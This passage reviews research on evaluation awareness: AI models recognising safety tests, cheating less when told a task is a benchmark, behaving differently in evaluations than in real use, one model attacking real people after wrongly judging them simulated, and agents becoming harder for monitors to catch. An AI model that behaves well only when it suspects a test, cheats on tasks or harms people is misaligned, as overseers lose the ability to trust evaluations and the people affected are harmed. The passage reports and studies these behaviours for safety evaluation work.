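A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *Instrumental Choices* searched the transcripts for signs that a model had recognized the test and found 11 clear cases, or 0.65 percent of samples. The researchers caution that a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. One of their ten models was Kimi K2.6, which can tell when it is being evaluated, according to research reported in Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

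More recent models show stronger signs of this. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. LessWrong user cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

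Test awareness can make a model look better or worse, so the direction of its effect matters. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. A low rate for the newer model may therefore underestimate how often it would cheat when it does not expect a test.

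*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what it was testing had substantial effects in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every rate, but could estimate its effect on a particular test by running that test with different descriptions of its purpose.

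A model may also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

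Tests like SysAdmin also rely on what a model writes about its reasons, which the judge uses to tell a technical mistake from a deliberate attempt to gain access. This evidence may become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Checking the final state of the environment, as *Instrumental Choices* does, depends less on the model's account of itself, but the state of a machine does not show what an agent has learned or who has come to depend on the agent.
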